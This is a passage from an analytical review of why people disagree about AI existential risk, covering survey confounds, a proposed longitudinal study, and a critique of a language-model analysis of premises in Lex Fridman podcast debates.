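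No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would accept AIs replacing humanity. The nearest evidence comes from Field's survey, in which 57% of respondents agreed with a statement about moral patients. People who think AIs could have lives worth caring about may find succession easier to accept. But safety researchers agreed with the statement most strongly, averaging 4.29 compared with 3.29 among academics. They were also the most worried about catastrophe, so concern for AI welfare evidently doesn't make people relaxed about extinction.

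### Communities that supply both values and beliefs

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members care about the distant future and worry about AI. The invented numbers in the table show how such a community could create a correlation between values and risk estimates even if neither influences the other.

| | Care strongly about the distant future | Of these, high risk estimate | Care less | Of these, high risk estimate |
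|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| 100 non-members | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Among members, caring about the distant future doesn't change the chance of a high estimate, and the same is true among non-members. But in a survey that ignored membership, people who care about the distant future would be more than twice as likely to give a high estimate as people who don't.

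Controlling for membership would solve this problem, but it could also hide some of the effect of values on beliefs. This would happen if people join because of their values and then hear arguments that raise their estimates. Holding methods fixed may have hidden a similar effect in the study of 71 research teams.

The control can also create a link where none exists. Suppose half of a population cares strongly about the future and half is worried about AI, independently, and everyone with at least one of these traits joins. All the members who don't care strongly about the future are then worried, because worry is the only reason they joined, while only half of the members who do care are worried. Among members, caring about the future would appear to reduce worry.

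Academic departments and AI companies may have similar effects. People at a company hear its view of the risk every day, and their income depends on its success. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found only mixed evidence that this biases people. They compared the public with 425 students finishing a graduate AI course, most of whom had worked in technology. The students were more positive than the public about self-driving cars, as self-interest would predict, but slightly less positive about AI recommendation systems, which also make a lot of money for the industry.

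Broad labels such as "academic" may miss the communities that shape people's risk estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared 25 people from academia with 64 others in the audience at Harvard and found no significant difference in their estimates. The audience as a whole was far more worried than AI researchers are, so choosing to attend such an event probably predicts a person's estimate better than their employer does. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Communities could influence estimates in the same way, with worried people seeking out discussions that make them more worried.

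Who gets invited matters too. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had not included conferences devoted to AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and guessed that the respondents would include more junior people and people keen to be heard.

### A study that could separate the influences

Researchers could measure the values, knowledge and social circles of about 2,000 people at the start of their careers in AI, before most have joined a company or a movement, and then follow them over time. A short quiz would measure knowledge better than self-ratings, because people can overstate how well they know a term. The invitation should be as vague about the topic as the one AI Impacts sent in 2023.

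Participants would estimate how likely several outcomes are, including a peaceful succession and a violent extinction, and rate how good or bad each would be. This would identify people like Jonas.

The researchers would then randomly assign half of the participants to a course of several weeks on the arguments for and against AI risk, and the other half to an equally long course on something else. Separately, fellowships with more qualified applicants than places would choose among them by lottery. Since everyone in the lottery wanted to join, later differences between winners and losers would come from the fellowship, not from the kind of people who apply.

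| Result after several years | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Starting values predict how estimates change, even among people with the same knowledge and social circle | Values shape beliefs |
| The course changes estimates, and values change afterward | Beliefs shape values |
| Lottery winners change both their values and their estimates much more than people who took the course | Communities supply both |
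| The course changes estimates by about the same amount whatever people's values, and the change lasts | Missing information was a large part of the disagreement |

The study would need to be this large because the effects may be small. A study needs about 650 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the −0.11 that Bao found. With 111 people, Field had that chance only for correlations of about 0.27 or stronger.

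If winners became more worried, the lottery wouldn't show whether they had learned more, made worried friends or started careers that depend on the danger being real. Comparing winners with people who took the course would show roughly how much learning contributed. To separate the effects of friends and career, the researchers would need some fellowships that lead to jobs in AI safety and some that don't.

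## What kinds of premises divide the two sides in public argument

People who argue about AI risk in public give reasons for their views, though they rarely fill in surveys about their values. People with different values should often disagree about what is good or bad, while people who read the evidence differently should disagree about how AI works and what it will do. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for both kinds of disagreement in *Why They Disagree*, published in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. They used language models to analyze what guests said in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures.

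### From conversations to premises

Koçak and colleagues treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises and sort the premises into five types. The examples in the table come from guests' arguments.

| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term covers | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (the investor Marc Andreessen) |
| Factual | What is or was the case | Engineers made jet engines safe by fine-tuning them for decades (LeCun) |
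| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal | What leads to what | Gradual progress lets developers add guardrails as they go (LeCun) |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | It is good to move people from worse jobs to better ones (Altman) |

Under the precaution rule, a precaution is worth taking when p × f × L > C, where p is the probability of a catastrophe, f is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and C is the cost of the precaution. Factual, forecast and causal premises mostly affect p and f. Evaluative premises affect L and C, and definitional premises affect what counts as a catastrophe.

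At most steps, DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and a third model compared their answers and made the final decision. The models turned each guest's arguments into chains, usually with four to seven premises. They marked a premise as implicit if the guest had not stated it but the argument needed it. They then assigned each conclusion to one or more topics and labeled it optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on each.

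Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, which make 9,222 pairs. They dropped the 40 pairs in which the same person had reached both conclusions, leaving 9,182. The models then analyzed each pair in three steps.

1. They asked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, the pair disagrees.
2. They looked for premises in the two chains that contradict each other. Each contradiction is a divergence.
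3. They asked whether a divergence would disappear if the speakers settled some other one. If so, it is derivative. If not, it is a root, and a pair can have several roots.

The models judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs disagreed, or 82%. In the debate about jobs, only 37% of the pairs did.

### Causes and forecasts

The models found at least one divergence in 7,477 of the disagreeing pairs on existential risk. The table shows averages across pairs. Its first column gives each type's share of the two speakers' premises. If every premise were equally likely to be disputed, we would expect each type to have the same share of the divergences.

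| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of all divergences | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 3.1% | 4.0% |

About two-thirds of the root disputes are about causes or about what will happen. Guests make claims about the present and the past much more often than they dispute each other's.

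Each conclusion appears in many pairs, so the 7,477 pairs contain far less information than 7,477 separate debates would. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs. Evaluative roots were still 5.4 percentage points rarer than expected (95% interval 2.7 to 7.9).

But this shortfall exists only among the roots. Among all divergences, evaluative ones are 0.5 points rarer than expected, with an interval from 3.0 points below to 2.2 above, so guests contradict each other's value judgments about as often as the number of those judgments would predict. The models classified many of these clashes as derivative, meaning they would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement. That is often plausible, since two people may judge AI development differently only because they expect different results from it. But the finding that values matter unusually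 little depends on how well the models separated roots from derivatives.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun concluded on the podcast that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven divergences between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of them at the root of their disagreement.

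The first root disagreement is over a forecast of how AI will develop. LeCun expects a series of gradually smarter systems, beginning with one as smart as a cat, and thinks developers will add guardrails along the way. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving, eventually modify themselves and come into contact with malevolent people. The models classified four other disagreements as derived from this one, including whether AI safety is better compared to jet engines or perpetual motion machines.

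The other two root disagreements are causal and factual. LeCun thinks that good AI systems can stop rogue ones, and that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy answers both claims by arguing that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. If he gave up that premise, both disagreements would disappear, so they could reasonably count as one.

The other four probably do not all depend on the forecast either. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require complex software to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, and that nobody has ever achieved this. His argument applies equally to slow and fast progress. Even if he agreed with LeCun about the speed, they would probably still disagree about whether guardrails can be made reliable enough.

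The two chains contain 23 premises: 12 factual, 7 causal, 3 forecasts and 1 definitional. Under the method's baseline, we would expect 52% of this pair's divergences to be factual and none to be evaluative. Koçak and colleagues comment that both men treat extinction as unacceptable, which is surely true, but neither chain includes a premise about how bad extinction would be, so the comparison could not have found a conflict of values.

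For the same two interviews, the first version of the study identified only one root, a factual disagreement about whether people can control AI through design. But across all pairs, causal premises and forecasts were overrepresented among the roots in both versions. LeCun's forecast matches the slow change that the skeptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration expected.

### A debate where values matter more

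Models that could not recognize conflicts of value would find few of them in any debate, so Koçak and colleagues also analyzed the debates about jobs and about whether AI companions and similar systems help or harm human relationships. Evaluative premises made up 29.6% of the roots in the relationship debate, compared with 11.1% for existential risk and 6.7% for jobs.

In one pair, Eugenia Kuyda, who created the companion chatbot Replika, argued that AI can reduce loneliness and that 80% of conversations with Replika make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned about AI personas on dating platforms because he prefers real human interaction. He didn't dispute her figures. The models classified all three divergences between them as evaluative.

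This is only weak evidence that the method works. Guests used more evaluative premises when they talked about relationships, so we would expect 25.7% of the roots to be evaluative anyway. The interval for the 4-point excess is wide, from −8.8 to 17.2 points, because it comes from only 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions. One of the divergences between Kuyda and Huberman is also questionable, because someone could easily accept her claim that a chatbot can make people feel understood and still share his preference for human company.

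The debate about jobs has a clearer example of a conflict of values. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected automation to displace workers. Altman thought the transition desirable, while Dalio thought a change that harms many people requires emergency planning even if people benefit on average. Two of the four roots of their disagreement were evaluative and two were causal, so the method can find a conflict of values in a debate that is mostly about other things.

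### Why value-driven disagreement may not show up

A guest's stated reasons may not be what convinced them. Koçak and colleagues answer that they analyze only the arguments people express. They assume that speakers try to be coherent, which does not require sincerity. This is a fair defense of the method, but it means that the results describe the public debate and are weak evidence of why people hold their views.

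Their own data suggest that something besides argument may help divide the two sides. After adjusting for topic, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than optimistic were only about 36% as high for industry leaders as for academics. Self-interest is one possible explanation, but the leaders' premises can't confirm it or rule it out.

A larger problem is that the study paired optimists with pessimists about extinction, which leaves out much of the disagreement that is value-driven in the strict sense. If Ana and Ben, who differ only in their values, both argued on the podcast that the risk is serious, the models would probably label both conclusions pessimistic and never compare them. The study would compare Ana with Carl, who differs from her only over p.

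A better test would compare people who favor different policies. Koçak and colleagues used models to find 38 optimistic and 65 pessimistic conclusions about AI regulation, enough for almost 2,500 pairs, but did not run the comparison on them. They would first have to label each conclusion by the policy it supports, since a guest who is pessimistic about regulation may think there is too much of it or too little.

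The low share of evaluative roots is good evidence that the two sides don't openly disagree about whether extinction would be bad. It is much weaker evidence against subtler ways that values could divide them. Suppose the probability of so low a share is 0.9 if the dispute is driven by evidence and 0.7 if it comes from differences like the one between Ana and Ben. The ratio is about 1.3, which would raise an undecided observer's probability that evidence drives the dispute from 50% to 56%. The low share is about equally likely whether people's estimates are shaped by evidence or by hopes and fears.

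Koçak and colleagues also cite FRI's adversarial collaboration in support, but that project mainly collected probabilities from its participants, so it was unlikely to reveal a conflict of values.

### Unstated values and selected guests

Guests often leave their values unstated. In the revised study, 42.5% of the evaluative premises were implicit, so the models had to infer them. The models supplied all the premises on Dalio's side of both evaluative roots with Altman. In the first version of the study, more than 90% of the evaluative premises were implicit. The guests' words were the same in both versions, so the share of values counted as unstated depends heavily on how the models look for them.

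The guests are also a selected group. Koçak and colleagues defend the choice because the guests shape what many other people think. That justifies using the podcast to study public debate, but the results may not apply to the thousands of researchers who answer surveys. Guests speaking to a large audience also have a reason to keep unpopular values quiet, though one argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a pathogen, because AI would probably do something interesting with the universe afterward. This is close to the view of Jonas, who would accept a peaceful succession.

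Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments about existential risk under five questions. They described the disagreement on two of them, whether AI is humanity's protector or successor and whether precaution is premature, as partly about evaluations, priorities or standards of evidence. These two questions cover 39 of the 101 optimistic chains they grouped and 29 of the 115 pessimistic ones. Values and standards therefore look more important in this summary than the 11.1% figure for roots suggests.

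Some of this difference comes from the categories. When a model used a label outside the five types, Koçak and colleagues counted as evaluative any dispute over whether evidence justifies a belief or an action, such as one about whether estimates of AI risk are a reason to act. But in a pair with Andreessen and Yudkowsky, the models had classified as factual a dispute over whether arguments about extinction are testable. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as evidence, which are hard to tell apart anyway.

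### How far to trust the models

Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains against what the guests had said. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 without reservation. But no human reviewers checked a sample of the premise types or of the decisions about which divergences were roots, and the main results depend on both.

For those steps, Koçak and colleagues rely on agreement between models. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflicts in the final list 74% of the time. When both found a conflict, they agreed on its type in 85% of cases. Both models' answers on whether a divergence was a root matched the final answer in 72.5% of cases. The models were reasonably consistent, but they could share a bias.

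The podcast study may have classified too many roots as causal. *Decoding cultural conflicts*, an earlier paper by Koçak and colleagues, tested language models on short descriptions of conflicts. According to the first version of the podcast study, the models identified the source of a conflict nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many conflicts to differences in beliefs about cause and effect. Those differences are also the largest category of roots in the podcast study. If a fifth of the causal roots were really evaluative, the evaluative share would rise from 11% to 19%, above the expected 16.6%.

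People could check this by classifying a few hundred divergences without seeing the models' answers. They could also give the models pairs of invented arguments, some of which differ only in a value, and count how many of those the models label as value differences.

### Other maps of the debate

Philosophers and AI safety researchers have also broken the debate into premises by hand. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists counterarguments beside each argument. One argument is that people will build highly competent AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and that these systems will end up controlling the future. The counterarguments are that AI may not tend to have harmful goals, that competence may not defeat every other form of power, and that the same reasoning would make corporations an existential risk. All three concern facts, forecasts or causes, which is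 consistent with the podcast study. But the argument's conclusion is itself a prediction, and people usually dispute predictions on empirical grounds.

An argument depends more directly on values when its conclusion is about what to do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three skeptical arguments as numbered premises. One is roughly as follows.

1. AI can pose an existential risk only through human frailty.
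2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. There are already good reasons to do that, whatever the risk from AI.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios such as an AI takeover.

The analysis treats the step to the conclusion as debatable, and whether that step holds depends partly on values. Suppose reducing human frailty would lower the risk from 10% to 4%. Ana would still want the safety test because her threshold was 2%, but Ben would not because his was 40%. So they could agree with every claim about frailty and still disagree about the conclusion.

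A project at AI Safety Camp, a research program, leaves values out. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Herrington) describes an online tree of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Users enter their own probability for each branch, see how much their p(doom) depends on each assumption, and compare their answers with other worldviews. The map could show exactly where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree. Ana and Ben could fill it in identically, because it covers how likely each catastrophe is but not how much they would give up to prevent it.
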